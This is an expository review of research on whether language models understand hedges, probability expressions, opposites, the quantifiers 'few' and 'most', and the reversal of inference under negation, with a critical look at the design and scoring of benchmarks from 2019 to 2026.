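In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) tested whether models detect when a hedge blocks an inference. They added each of nine adverbs, including "allegedly", "probably" and "supposedly", to 100 simple sentences, making 900 premise-hypothesis pairs. One premise was "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home", and its hypothesis was the same sentence without the adverb. The models had to classify each hypothesis as true, false or neutral given the premise, and the right answer was always "neutral".

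On a sample of 100 pairs, the majority of three human annotators gave the right answer every time. On the full set, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 70% and the June version 38%. GPT-3.5 scored just under 5%, and ChatGPT and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored about 9%.

Because every correct answer was "neutral", a model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 100%. A companion test of 100 pairs helps to correct for this. In each pair, the hypothesis replaced part of the premise with a word like "someone", so the correct answer was always "entailment". The June version of GPT-4 scored 100% and the March version scored 84%. The June version tended to answer "entailment", and the March version "neutral". The other models scored 53% or less even on this easier test, so they had trouble with much more than adverbs.

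The June model's tendency to answer "entailment" also produced errors when the researchers put phrases like "I hope" in front of the "someone" premises. The conclusions no longer followed, but the model still labeled 97% of them "entailment". For example, one premise was a hope that Crown Princess Mary of Denmark had given birth to a healthy boy, which doesn't entail that anyone had.

Basmov and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn entailment "naturally". However, they tested only models that had been trained further after pretraining, and they acknowledge that they could not tell which stage was responsible for the low scores. The scores are therefore poor evidence about next-token prediction, although they are good evidence about the chatbots of 2023.

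### The 2026 benchmark for "probably", "might" and "must"

Hasan and colleagues designed their benchmark to detect models that favour one answer. It has 14,320 short prompts covering 13 kinds of inference, ten valid and three invalid. One valid inference goes from "Savir is probably going to be at the party" to "Savir might be there". The invalid kinds go from "might" to "probably", from "probably" to "certain", and from two events each being probable to it being probable that both happen.

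The researchers asked about each inference in several ways, such as "Is it true that…?" and "Is it valid to conclude that…?", and in negated forms, such as "Is it false that…?" They also varied the names and activities. The 29 models had to answer yes or no, and the researchers switched off or reduced step-by-step reasoning wherever possible.

Their main measure, the competence floor, is the lower of two accuracies:

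Floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct)

Each accuracy is the average of two cells in the table below. A model that always answers "yes" has a floor of 0, and one that answers at random has a floor of 50%. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 50%. The table shows results for six of the 29, in per cent.

| Model | Valid, plain question (yes) | Valid, negated question (no) | Invalid, plain question (no) | Invalid, negated question (yes) | Floor |
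|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 37.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 49.1 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5 | 43.5 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 71.0 | 88.7 | 23.9 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 87.8 | 9.5 |

Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to nearly every question, which its overall accuracy of 54.8% would not have shown. Llama 3.1 8B did not strongly favor either answer, but its accuracy was close to chance throughout. For these models, the floor is a useful correction to overall accuracy.

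For the stronger models, the low floors come mostly from negated questions about invalid inferences, and the benchmark's answers to many of these questions are doubtful. Suppose we know only that Savir might be at the party. Is it false that Savir will probably be there? The benchmark's answer is "yes", but "might" leaves the matter open. A careful reader could therefore answer "no" both when asked whether the conclusion is true and when asked whether it is false. The benchmark would mark the first answer right and the second wrong.

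The question "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" avoids this difficulty, because an inference can be invalid even if its conclusion is true. On the questions about whether a conclusion was valid or invalid, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% to the nearest point, Sonnet 88% and Opus 84%, but OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss 120B scored only 63%.

Hasan and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the same negation. The models' average accuracy was 52.3% when the question contained "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% when it contained "not correct" or "not valid". 25 of the 29 models did better with the prefix "in-". Sonnet's accuracy fell from 78.5% with the prefix to 17.5% with "not", and Opus's fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

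These figures don't show that the models failed to understand "not", because the questions are ambiguous. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that the museum is free?" usually invites the answer "yes" if the museum is free, but the benchmark counts "no" as correct. Opus said "yes" to 66.4% of the questions with "not" and 10% of those with the prefix, as we would expect if it often took the "not" questions as requests for agreement. The researchers acknowledge the ambiguity but did not collect human answers, which would show how people interpret the questions.

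The wording "Does it not follow that…?" has the same problem, and accuracy on it was only 29.2%. The strongest models scored about 50% on the plain and negated versions combined, which is what they would score if they gave the same, usually sensible, answer to both.

Some of the inferences are questionable too. "Savir must be at the party" can mean that Savir is obliged to attend, which does not imply that Savir probably will. The benchmark defines "probably" as a probability of at least one half. At exactly one half, rain and no rain would both be probable, which breaks the rule that if something is probable, its opposite is not. Leaving out this rule and another contestable one did not change the number of models above 50%.

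Sonnet usually rejected the inference that two events are probable together because each is probable when the events were two people attending the same party. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 56% when the events were one person attending an event and giving a presentation. This change in wording may have mattered because people who give presentations at an event normally attend it. If the presentation has a probability of 0.6, the presentation and attendance together also have a probability of about 0.6, so the conclusion is reasonable even though logic alone doesn't guarantee it.

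The plain questions are the best evidence in the study because they avoid most of the trouble with negation. Ten models scored above 50% on both the valid and the invalid inferences, and the most biased models still did worst. Gemma 4 31B scored about 98% on both, which shows that a model can handle most of these inferences even with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Many smaller models failed under the same conditions, which suggests that size or training makes a large difference. This does not show that next-token prediction caused the failures, because the smaller models, like Gemma, had further training.

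### How likely is "likely"?

A model might know roughly what probability "likely" expresses and still reason badly with the word. Researchers test that knowledge by asking models to turn hedges into probabilities and comparing the results with people's answers.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people, and then ten models, sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. Seven of the models gave answers broadly like people's. But when a statement was about a known fact, whether it was true affected the models' answers much more than people's. The models' answers partly reflected their own confidence in the statement instead of the speaker's.

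Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found larger differences. They compared models' answers for 17 expressions with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12, with a gap of 15 percentage points between the medians for "likely". GPT-4 matched people closely on "almost certain" and "about even". The study later appeared in *npj Complexity*. Kejriwal wrote in Fortune (2026) that chatbots often fail to match people when they communicate uncertainty, but the GPT models in the 2024 version of the study were already old by then.

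More recent models come closer. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people, but rated most of them as somewhat more probable. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The human average combines answers from some people who put "possible" near 0 and others who put it near 50.

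The models' values for "likely" and "unlikely" were also closer to exact opposites than people's were. The values of exact opposites would add up to 100. The models' averages added up to about 96, and the human averages to only 85. According to the abstract, models overestimate negative expressions such as "unlikely" in particular, but the evidence for this is weak. The extra difference for negative expressions averaged 2.1 points, was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers.

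Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number and asked for a word that fitted, then asked in a separate query what number that word represented. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by only 4.5, but four models did worse than 25, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-5.4-nano. Within families, larger models seemed to be more consistent, with an error of 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano.

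The researchers suggest that models learn the ordering of these words from the text they read in pretraining. This is plausible because people use "almost certain" and "unlikely" in very different circumstances. Surveys that assign numbers to such words also go back decades, including work for the CIA, so a model may have read some of the answers. Comparing base models with their tuned versions would better test what pretraining contributes.

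### Categories, synonyms and opposites

Synonyms pick out roughly the same set of things, and opposites pick out sets that do not overlap, but some things may belong to neither set. For example, a person can be neither happy nor unhappy, so "not unhappy" does not mean "happy".

Models learn at least some categories from raw text, as BERT's answers about robins showed, but using such knowledge to judge an inference is harder. Basmov and colleagues tested inferences between more and less specific descriptions. The June 2023 GPT-4 accepted 70% of the valid ones, such as from planting "blue and purple pansies" to planting pansies, while people accepted 89%. On invalid ones, such as from making a dress to making a long dress, the model was right 56% of the time and people 94%. The model did poorly on both kinds, so a preference for one answer cannot fully explain its mistakes.

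Opposites are hard for a system that learns from context. Soup can be hot or cold in otherwise identical sentences, so next-word prediction rewards a model for giving both words a reasonable probability. GPT-J, a base model, did no better than chance at telling antonyms from synonyms, and Truong and colleagues blamed the training objective. But their examples show that it had learned something about opposites. After "Greed is an antonym of", its five likeliest words included "altruism", "self-sacrifice" and "self-denial". It did worse with "finale", suggesting "last" and "finality". Its knowledge was patchy, but the greed example suggests that the chance-level score was partly due to the question's format.

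Negated adjectives are a more delicate test, because the inferences people draw from them reflect what speakers usually mean rather than rules of logic. People readily take "He is not tall" to mean he is fairly short, but are less inclined to take "He is not short" to mean he is fairly tall. The difference should be greater for pairs like "lucky" and "unlucky". A speaker who meant "lucky" could just say it, so the longer phrase "not unlucky" suggests something weaker.

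Hénot-Mortier (2024), in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, tested GPT-2, BERT and two other models of that generation for this pattern, using 107 pairs of adjectives. "He is not lucky. She too is unlucky" should be less surprising than "He is not unlucky. She too is lucky" for a model that follows the human pattern. Three of the four models showed this difference on average.

A closer look suggests that GPT-2 produced this result for the wrong reason. The difference came mainly from the first adjective, not the second. GPT-2 assigned low probability to words like "unlucky" after "not", before it had reached the sentence that was meant to reveal the inference. Negative adjectives are also rarer than positive ones, and GPT-2 assigned lower probability to sentences with rarer adjectives.

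Hénot-Mortier also examined the vectors (lists of numbers) that the models use to represent words. In a simplified two-dimensional plot, adjectives and their opposites grouped together, while the negated phrases formed a separate group. If negation reversed meaning in these vectors, "not lucky" should have been near "unlucky". However, the vector for each negated phrase was an average that included the vector for "not", which would tend to make all the negated phrases' vectors similar even if the model handled negation correctly.

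The way models split words into tokens may make opposites harder to learn. A model could more easily connect "unlucky" with "lucky" if it received "un" and "lucky" as separate tokens. For the adjectives with negative prefixes in this study, GPT-2's tokeniser separated the prefix from the rest of the word only 21% of the time, compared with 60% for BERT's.

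## Do models take account of "few" and "most"?

"Most squirrels gather nuts" and "Few squirrels gather nuts" differ by one word and make opposite claims. A model that takes account of that word should make different predictions after "Most squirrels gather" and "Few squirrels gather". Two papers from 2023 examined the same predictions from 22 models and disagreed about whether larger models are better or worse at distinguishing the two.

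### Nuts and nails

*Rarely a problem?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) uses 960 sentences from two experiments in which Urbach and Kutas (2010) recorded people's brain responses to quantifiers. The sentences come from 120 frames, with eight versions of each. One frame begins with "Most squirrels gather", "Few squirrels gather", "Squirrels often gather" or "Squirrels rarely gather", and ends with either "nuts", the typical word, or "nails", the atypical one. Other frames use pairs such as "almost all" and "almost no", or "lots of" and "hardly any". Michaelov and Bergen call quantifiers like "most" and "often" most-type, and those like "few" and "rarely" few-type.

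The 22 models ranged from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Eighteen were base models, and the other four were early InstructGPT models. Truong and colleagues labelled the largest of these four, text-davinci-001, GPT-3.

For each sentence, the researchers measured the surprisal of the final word given the words before it, adding up the surprisals of its tokens if it had several. They counted a model as correct if the typical word had the lower surprisal after a most-type quantifier, or if the atypical word did after a few-type quantifier. Each frame contains two pairs of quantifiers, so there were 240 comparisons of each type.

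The researchers also measured how often a model was correct for both quantifiers in a pair, such as "most" and "few". They call this "sensitivity", but "joint accuracy" is a better name, because a model can respond to the quantifier and still get one of the two answers wrong.

The table gives results in per cent for the smallest and largest model in each family. The last two columns come from a second experiment, which added a full stop after the final word.

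| Model | Most-type accuracy | Few-type accuracy | Joint accuracy | Few-type, with full stop | Joint, with full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 85.0 | 14.2 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 94.2 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 82.9 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 18.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 96.3 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| OPT 125M | 86.7 | 12.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| OPT 13B | 96.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
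| GPT-3 2.7B | 91.7 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3 175B | 97.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| InstructGPT 2.7B | 82.9 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 24.2 | 7.5 |
| InstructGPT 175B | 97.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

In every family, the largest model did better than the smallest after most-type quantifiers and worse after few-type ones. The decline after few-type quantifiers is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models get larger. Joint accuracy showed no clear trend and never exceeded 5.0% (12 of 240 pairs) in the first experiment.

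A model that ignored the quantifier would prefer the same word in both contexts, so its most-type and few-type accuracies would add up to exactly 100%. In the first experiment, the sum is within about three points of 100% for every model in the table. It is exactly 100% for the largest OPT model, which preferred the same word after both quantifiers every time.

A sentence that begins "Few farmers grow crops" can still end sensibly, for example with "in the winter", so Michaelov and Bergen added the full stop and included its surprisal in the total. The models were then tested on "crops" as the end of the sentence. Few-type accuracy rose for every model, most-type accuracy fell for all but two, and joint accuracy peaked at 7.5%. The largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did slightly better after few-type quantifiers than the second-largest, which could be chance or the start of a recovery at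 larger sizes.

Two InstructGPT models share the top joint accuracy of 7.5%, but they reached it in different ways. A model can also change its preference in the wrong direction, choosing "nails" after "most" and "nuts" after "few". The share of pairs on which it does so follows from the published scores:

wrong-way changes = 1 + joint accuracy − most-type accuracy − few-type accuracy

With the full stop, the 2.7-billion-parameter InstructGPT changed its preference the right way on 18 pairs and the wrong way on 14, which is not much better than changing it at random. The 175-billion-parameter version also changed the right way on 18 pairs, but never the wrong way. The larger model responded to the quantifier much more reliably, even though its few-type accuracy was less than half the smaller model's. The base GPT-3 models don't show the same improvement. The smallest changed the right way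 on five pairs and the wrong way on one, while the largest changed the right way on nine and the wrong way on three.

### How people respond to the same sentences

Urbach and Kutas measured the N400, a brain signal that is smaller when a word is more expected. "Crops" produced a smaller N400 than "worms" even after "Few farmers grow". The quantifier affected the signal somewhat, but not enough to reverse this difference. When people had time to judge the complete sentences, they found "Few farmers grow crops" less plausible than "Few farmers grow worms".

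The accuracy rule uses these considered judgements as the standard for models, although predicting the next word is closer to what the N400 measures. People would also fail the few-type test if researchers scored their N400s by the same rule. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that as models get larger, their predictions become more like people's immediate expectations, even where those expectations conflict with people's considered judgements.

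Urbach and Kutas's result may partly reflect how such experiments present sentences, usually one word at a time on a screen. Freunberger and Nieuwland (2016), in *Incremental comprehension of spoken quantifier sentences*, played people spoken sentences instead and found that listeners took account of both positive and negative quantifiers immediately, so people are not always slow to respond to "few".

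Larger models do not always match people's immediate processing better, either. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes Oh and Schuler's finding that models' surprisals predict reading times better until the models have trained on about 2 billion words of text, and worse after that. Reading times and N400s are different measures, so this finding limits Michaelov and Bergen's suggestion but doesn't refute it.

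A good predictor probably should not prefer "nails" to "nuts" after "Few squirrels gather", whatever people's brains do. Hardly anyone has a reason to write that few squirrels gather nails, just as hardly anyone has a reason to write "A robin is not a tree". But someone might well write "Few squirrels gather nuts" in a report on a bad autumn.

Michaelov and Bergen think this gap between probable and plausible sentences may be a flaw in the training objective. They also point to the data, which gives models fewer examples of few-type quantifiers. These appeared in 0.67% of sentences in a collection of Wikipedia articles, while most-type quantifiers appeared in 4.68%, about seven times as many. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations, because all the models had the same kind of objective and learned from text that the researchers did not control.

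### The same test without the quantifier

Gupta reanalysed Michaelov and Bergen's probabilities and argued that their test did not measure quantifier comprehension. The most telling evidence came from a version of the test with no quantifier, which compared a typical and an atypical word after each phrase, such as "mail" and "oil" after "Postmen carry". Larger models gave the typical word the higher probability more often, and the resulting curves looked almost the same as those for the original test.

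The fall in few-type accuracy therefore shows mainly that larger models know more about what is typical, such as what postmen carry, not that they understand "few" less well. Michaelov and Bergen had offered much the same explanation themselves, however, attributing the decline to growing sensitivity to typicality combined with low sensitivity to quantifiers. The similarity of the curves supports both parts of this explanation, since they would have differed more if quantifiers had often reversed a model's preference.

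Gupta also objected to the choice of words, because the typical word was never among one GPT-2 model's 100 most likely continuations. This matters little, because the test compares only two words, and after "most" the models nearly always ranked them as people would. A better objection is that "oil" is an arbitrary alternative to "mail". After "Few postmen carry", a model could reasonably shift probability from "mail" to "guns" or "umbrellas" without making "oil" more likely than "mail".

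Gupta instead kept the word the same and changed the quantifier. "Mail" should have a higher surprisal after "Few postmen carry" than after "Most postmen carry", and the reverse should hold for "oil". Larger models did better on this test, with the largest GPT-3 reaching about 61%.

Random changes would score 50%, so 61% is a weak result. A model would get that score if the quantifier moved its predictions the right way in 22% of cases and had a random effect in the rest. But the trend is the opposite of the one Michaelov and Bergen found with the same models and sentences.

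### How one model can pass and fail

A pair of invented models shows how the trends can point in opposite directions. Suppose that they give these surprisals, in bits:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| "nuts" after "Most squirrels gather" | 3 | 9 |
| "nails" after "Most squirrels gather" | 13 | 10 |
| "nuts" after "Few squirrels gather" | 5 | 10 |
| "nails" after "Few squirrels gather" | 12 | 9 |
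| Most-type accuracy | right | right |
| Few-type accuracy | wrong | right |
| Joint accuracy | fail | pass |
| Directional sensitivity | pass | pass |

After "most", the larger model assigns "nuts" 1,024 times the probability of "nails", a surprisal difference of 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). After "few", the difference falls to 7 bits, so "nuts" is only 128 times as likely, an eightfold drop. The model passes on directional sensitivity, which measures only whether the odds move the right way. It fails on few-type accuracy, and therefore on joint accuracy, because "nuts" is still more likely than "nails" after "few".

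The smaller model only weakly associates squirrels with gathering nuts. It assigns "nuts" twice the probability of "nails" after "most" and half the probability after "few". The quantifier changes the odds by a factor of only four, but that is enough to reverse the preference. The smaller model therefore passes every test, even though it responds less strongly to "few" than the larger model does.

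Accuracy thus shows whether a quantifier outweighs everything else a model has learned about the words. That may be what matters to someone choosing a model to complete sentences. As a test of whether the quantifier affects a model's predictions at all, however, accuracy is biased against models that have learned more. Joint accuracy helps rule out a fixed preference for the typical word, but it has the same bias.

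Directional sensitivity removes the bias, but a model can pass if the odds move by only a thousandth of a bit in the right direction, so the size of the change should be reported with the score. Even a large change might only reflect a tendency to assign higher probability to unusual words after "few".

Gupta's test differs slightly from directional sensitivity because it scores each word separately. If the larger model had given "nails" 14 bits after "few" instead of 12, both words would have become less likely, and Gupta's test would have marked "nails" wrong. The odds between the two words would still have moved the right way, from 10 bits to 9. These odds are the better measure because a quantifier can easily make both words less likely, for example by making some other continuation more likely.

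In a further test, Gupta compared each sentence with the same phrase without a quantifier. Adding "few" to "Postmen carry" should make "mail" less likely, and adding "most" should make it more likely. Larger models did better with "few" but worse with "most", and Gupta describes the latter result as inverse scaling in the comprehension of most-type quantifiers.

The conclusion about "most" rests on the questionable assumption that adding the word should make "mail" more likely after "postmen carry". "Postmen carry mail" is already a claim about postmen in general, and "Most postmen carry mail" even suggests that some don't. Someone who begins a sentence with "Most postmen carry" probably has something less obvious in mind, such as a torch, so a model that predicts text well should give "mail" a lower probability. Without a comparison with real text, we can't conclude from the falling scores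 that larger models understand "most" less well.

### From predicting words to judging quantities

Another way to test quantifiers is to state the numbers and ask whether a sentence is true. This avoids the problem of typical words, since nothing about tables or mountains makes it more likely that half of them are large.

*GQG* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) presents 18,360 such questions, built for GenBench, a workshop on how well language systems generalise. Each prompt describes 50 objects, some large and the rest small, and asks about a quantity such as "at least 3", "all" or "more than half". The set doesn't include "few" or "most", although "more than half" matches the standard definition of "most".

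The researchers tested five Pythia base models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models' accuracy ranged from 46% to 52%, and size made no consistent difference. All five would have done better by always answering "false", which was correct for 53.2% of the questions.

The published scores suggest that the models differed in which answer they favoured, not in how well they understood the questions. The 6.9-billion-parameter model seems to have answered "true" about 96% of the time, and the 1-billion-parameter model about 23%. These estimates assume that the paper's precision and recall columns are swapped, because the reported accuracies make sense only if they are. Base models often do not treat a prompt as a question, so the results are weak evidence of what Pythia learned about quantifiers in pretraining.

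"Few" is harder to test this way because it has no fixed threshold. *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of vague quantifiers in models that process images, describes an earlier test that counted "few" as correct only below 17%. Such a test could penalize a model for drawing the line at 20%, which many people would accept. The paper also reports earlier findings that language models are closer to people on precise quantifiers than on vague ones.

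Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed pictures of 100 black squares and white circles to five models and 240 people, 40 in each of six languages. Both groups completed "[…] objects are squares" with "most", "many", "some" or "a few", or the equivalent in another language. They also estimated the share of squares, so the researchers could tell poor counting from unusual use of a quantifier.

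The two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, estimated the shares more accurately than the three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. But all five used at least some of the quantifiers differently from people. People's use of "most" peaked when they thought 91% to 100% of the objects were squares. The reasoning models' use of it peaked somewhere between 51% and 70%, and the general-purpose models' use between 51% and 60%.

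Choosing "most" to describe 55% of the objects is unusual but correct by the standard definition. People may also have preferred "most" for higher shares partly because they couldn't answer "almost all", which would be a natural description of 95 squares out of 100.

GPT-4o made a more serious mistake. It used "most" at nearly every proportion, and the middle half of its uses ran from 40% to 70%. The proportions were GPT-4o's own estimates, so miscounting can't explain why it sometimes used "most" for fewer than half of the objects.

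Montero and colleagues suggest that the problem may arise because models learn meaning from patterns in text, which works better for words like "dog" than for words like "not" or "many". Their experiment does not test this explanation, because all five models had training beyond next-token prediction and had to connect the words to pictures as well as to other words. The reasoning models also put quantifiers in a more human-like order than the general-purpose models did, so later training may make a considerable difference.

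The study is less informative about "few", because the list English speakers chose from included "a few" but not "few". "A few dogs barked" draws attention to the dogs that barked, while "Few dogs barked" draws attention to how many did not. The Italian version included "pochi", which usually means "few", but only as one of four options, and it did not test whether models understood the word's negative force.

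### "All the hearts" and "the hearts"

A newer study tests quantifiers in a case where leaving one out makes a sentence hard to judge as true or false. Suppose that three of the five hearts on a card are red. "All the hearts were red" is false, and "Not all the hearts were red" is true. But neither "The hearts were red" nor "The hearts weren't red" is true. Many linguists conclude that these last two sentences are neither true nor false, and adults often judge them that way.

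In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) turned 100 scenarios of this kind into 1,000 test items and gave them to seven instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "neither".

All seven models scored at least 96% on "all" and 99% on "not all". But both phrases were tested only on mixed groups, so "all" was always false and "not all" always true, and a model could have scored 100% without using the description. The items about uniform groups are better evidence. "The hearts weren't red" is true if none of the hearts is red and false if all of them are, so a model has to take account of both the description and the "not". Every model averaged at least 95% on these items.

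When the group was mixed, the models answered "neither" to both "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" in only 5% of scenarios on average. The best model, Gemma 2, did so in 15%. The models called the negated sentence false 84% of the time.

It is debatable whether these answers show a lack of understanding. The prompt asked the model to act as a strict logician, which may have encouraged it to choose between true and false. In an earlier experiment that offered people only those two answers, 23 of 25 adults rejected both sentences. Nakshbandi and colleagues compared the models with people in studies like this one, but did not test people with the items and instructions they gave the models.

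The models' explanations suggest that they learned at least part of the meaning. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 92% of the explanations for calling the positive sentence false restated it as a claim about all members of the group. On that reading, one exception makes the sentence untrue, and the models treated "not true" as "false". Like people, the models also accepted the positive sentence more often when there was only one exception (25% of the time) than when the group was evenly divided (9%).

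Prompt wording also had a large effect. When the researchers added an explanation that such sentences are neither true nor false if the group is mixed, Yi-1.5 answered "neither" for both sentences in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%. Llama 3.1 8B instead labelled both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. A score from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how well either model handles such sentences.

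### No retest on current models

None of these later studies repeats the 2023 comparison of "few" and "most", and no one appears to have published a retest of Michaelov and Bergen's sentences on models from 2025 or 2026. Their largest model had 175 billion parameters, and they warned that inverse scaling sometimes reverses in larger models. Their largest InstructGPT model showed signs of improvement, which makes a reversal worth checking for, but this evidence comes from a handful of sentence pairs, and the model is now several generations old.

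A retest would probably take little time or money, because the data and code are public and the 13 smaller open models took only 43 minutes to run on one graphics processor. It should report both which of the two words is more likely and how far "few" shifts the odds between them. Otherwise, a model that responded more strongly to "few" could still get a lower score because it had learned a stronger association between squirrels and the typical word.

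## Do models know when an inference reverses direction?

A model could adjust its word predictions sensibly after "few" and still fail to infer "Few dogs barked loudly" from "Few dogs barked". It would have to combine the fact that barking loudly is a kind of barking with the fact that "few" reverses the usual direction of inference. Researchers have mostly tested this combination with "not", where the right answers are clearest.

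### A shortcut that fails under negation

Each negation reverses the direction of inference, so a model that judges these inferences correctly has to work out which of two words is more general, count the negations that apply to them, and reverse the direction if the number is odd.

A model that skipped the counting would accept every inference from specific to general and reject every inference from general to specific. The last column of the table shows the answers it would give.

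| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | Answer without counting negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann owns a dog | Ann owns an animal | yes | yes |
| Ann owns an animal | Ann owns a dog | no | no |
| Ann does not own a dog | Ann does not own an animal | no | yes |
| Ann does not own an animal | Ann does not own a dog | yes | no |
| It is not true that Ann does not own a dog | It is not true that Ann does not own an animal | yes | yes |
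| It is not true that Ann does not own an animal | It is not true that Ann does not own a dog | no | no |

This model would score 100% on sentences with no negation, 0% with one and 100% with two. If half the sentences in a test had no negation and half had one, it would score 50%, the same as guessing, even though it has learned that dogs are animals. A score near zero on the negated sentences is more informative than a score near 50%, because it means that the model has learned how the words are related but applies the relation in the wrong direction.

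### Downward inferences in MED

*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large test with a wide range of these inferences, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). "Monotonicity" is the linguists' term for the direction of inference that a position allows. FraCaS had only 37 suitable problems and GLUE's diagnostic set only 93. MED has 5,382 pairs of sentences: 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 that involve positions allowing neither direction, such as those after "exactly one".

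For most of the pairs, crowd workers made an underlined part of a sentence more specific, for example by changing "music" to "rock 'n' roll" in "Tom hardly ever listens to music". A program determined the correct label from the grammar, and three workers then judged each pair. The researchers kept only the 3,354 of the 15,339 pairs on which all three workers agreed with the program's label. They created more by swapping premise and hypothesis, and took another 1,314 from linguistics publications and older tests.

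The models had already learned the NLI task from SNLI or MultiNLI, two large collections of labelled pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training data | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label in that column | 65.5 | 63.3 |
| BiMPM, SNLI | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| ESIM, SNLI | 71.1 | 45.2 |
| KIM, SNLI | 78.8 | 30.3 |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 |
| BERT, MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0 | 70.3 |

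BERT and KIM, the models with the most information about word meanings, did best on upward inferences and worst on downward ones. The shortcut of ignoring direction would produce this pattern, because a model that uses it gets downward inferences wrong more consistently as its information about word meanings improves.

The training data contained few examples that could have taught the models to do better. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in the whole MultiNLI training set. When they added about 36,000 automatically generated pairs, most of them downward, BERT's downward accuracy rose from 22.8% to 70.3%. The extra pairs came from a dataset the same team had introduced in *HELP* (2019).

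BERT's upward accuracy fell at the same time, and the published breakdown shows that most of the drop came from 240 pairs in which two downward-entailing expressions cancel each other out. For example, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". Accuracy on these pairs fell from 74.2% to 28.7%, while accuracy on the other upward pairs barely changed, from about 84% to 83%. BERT had apparently learned to reverse the inference for one expression like "not" or "every", but not to reverse it back for a second.

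BERT also had trouble with "few". Every model failed on the same 394 problems, and 148 of these were downward inferences with "few", such as the step from "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers" to a sentence about typical readers only. When the researchers replaced "few" with "a few", which reverses the direction, BERT gave the same answers.

Some of MED's labels are disputable. It labels "If it is fine tomorrow, we'll go on a picnic" as entailing "If it is fine tomorrow in the field, we'll go on a picnic". By the same reasoning, "If you strike this match, it will light" would entail "If you strike this match under water, it will light". Even with the extra training, BERT got only 20% of the downward items with conditionals right, but some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

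### What a thousand examples of "not" taught

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) avoided such disputes in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* by testing only "not". They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the reverse. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 1,476 pairs without a relevant negation and 1,202 with one, and half the inferences in each group are valid.

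After training on SNLI, BERT scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on those with it, almost exactly what a model using the shortcut would score. The training data could again be the cause, because only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding it hardly changed the results. Examples with "not" in both sentences don't help much if their answers rarely depend on the direction of inference.

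The researchers then trained BERT on up to 1,002 of the negated pairs and tested it on 200 others with different nouns, so memorising what to do with "instrument" or "food" would not help with "dog" or "building". BERT scored 90.0% with SNLI training and 96.7% without it. A version with no pretraining reached only 62.3%. Pretraining had evidently taught BERT how nouns are related, and a small number of labelled examples was enough to teach it the reversal. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining leaves a model unable to handle such inferences, although BERT was pretrained to predict masked words, not next tokens.

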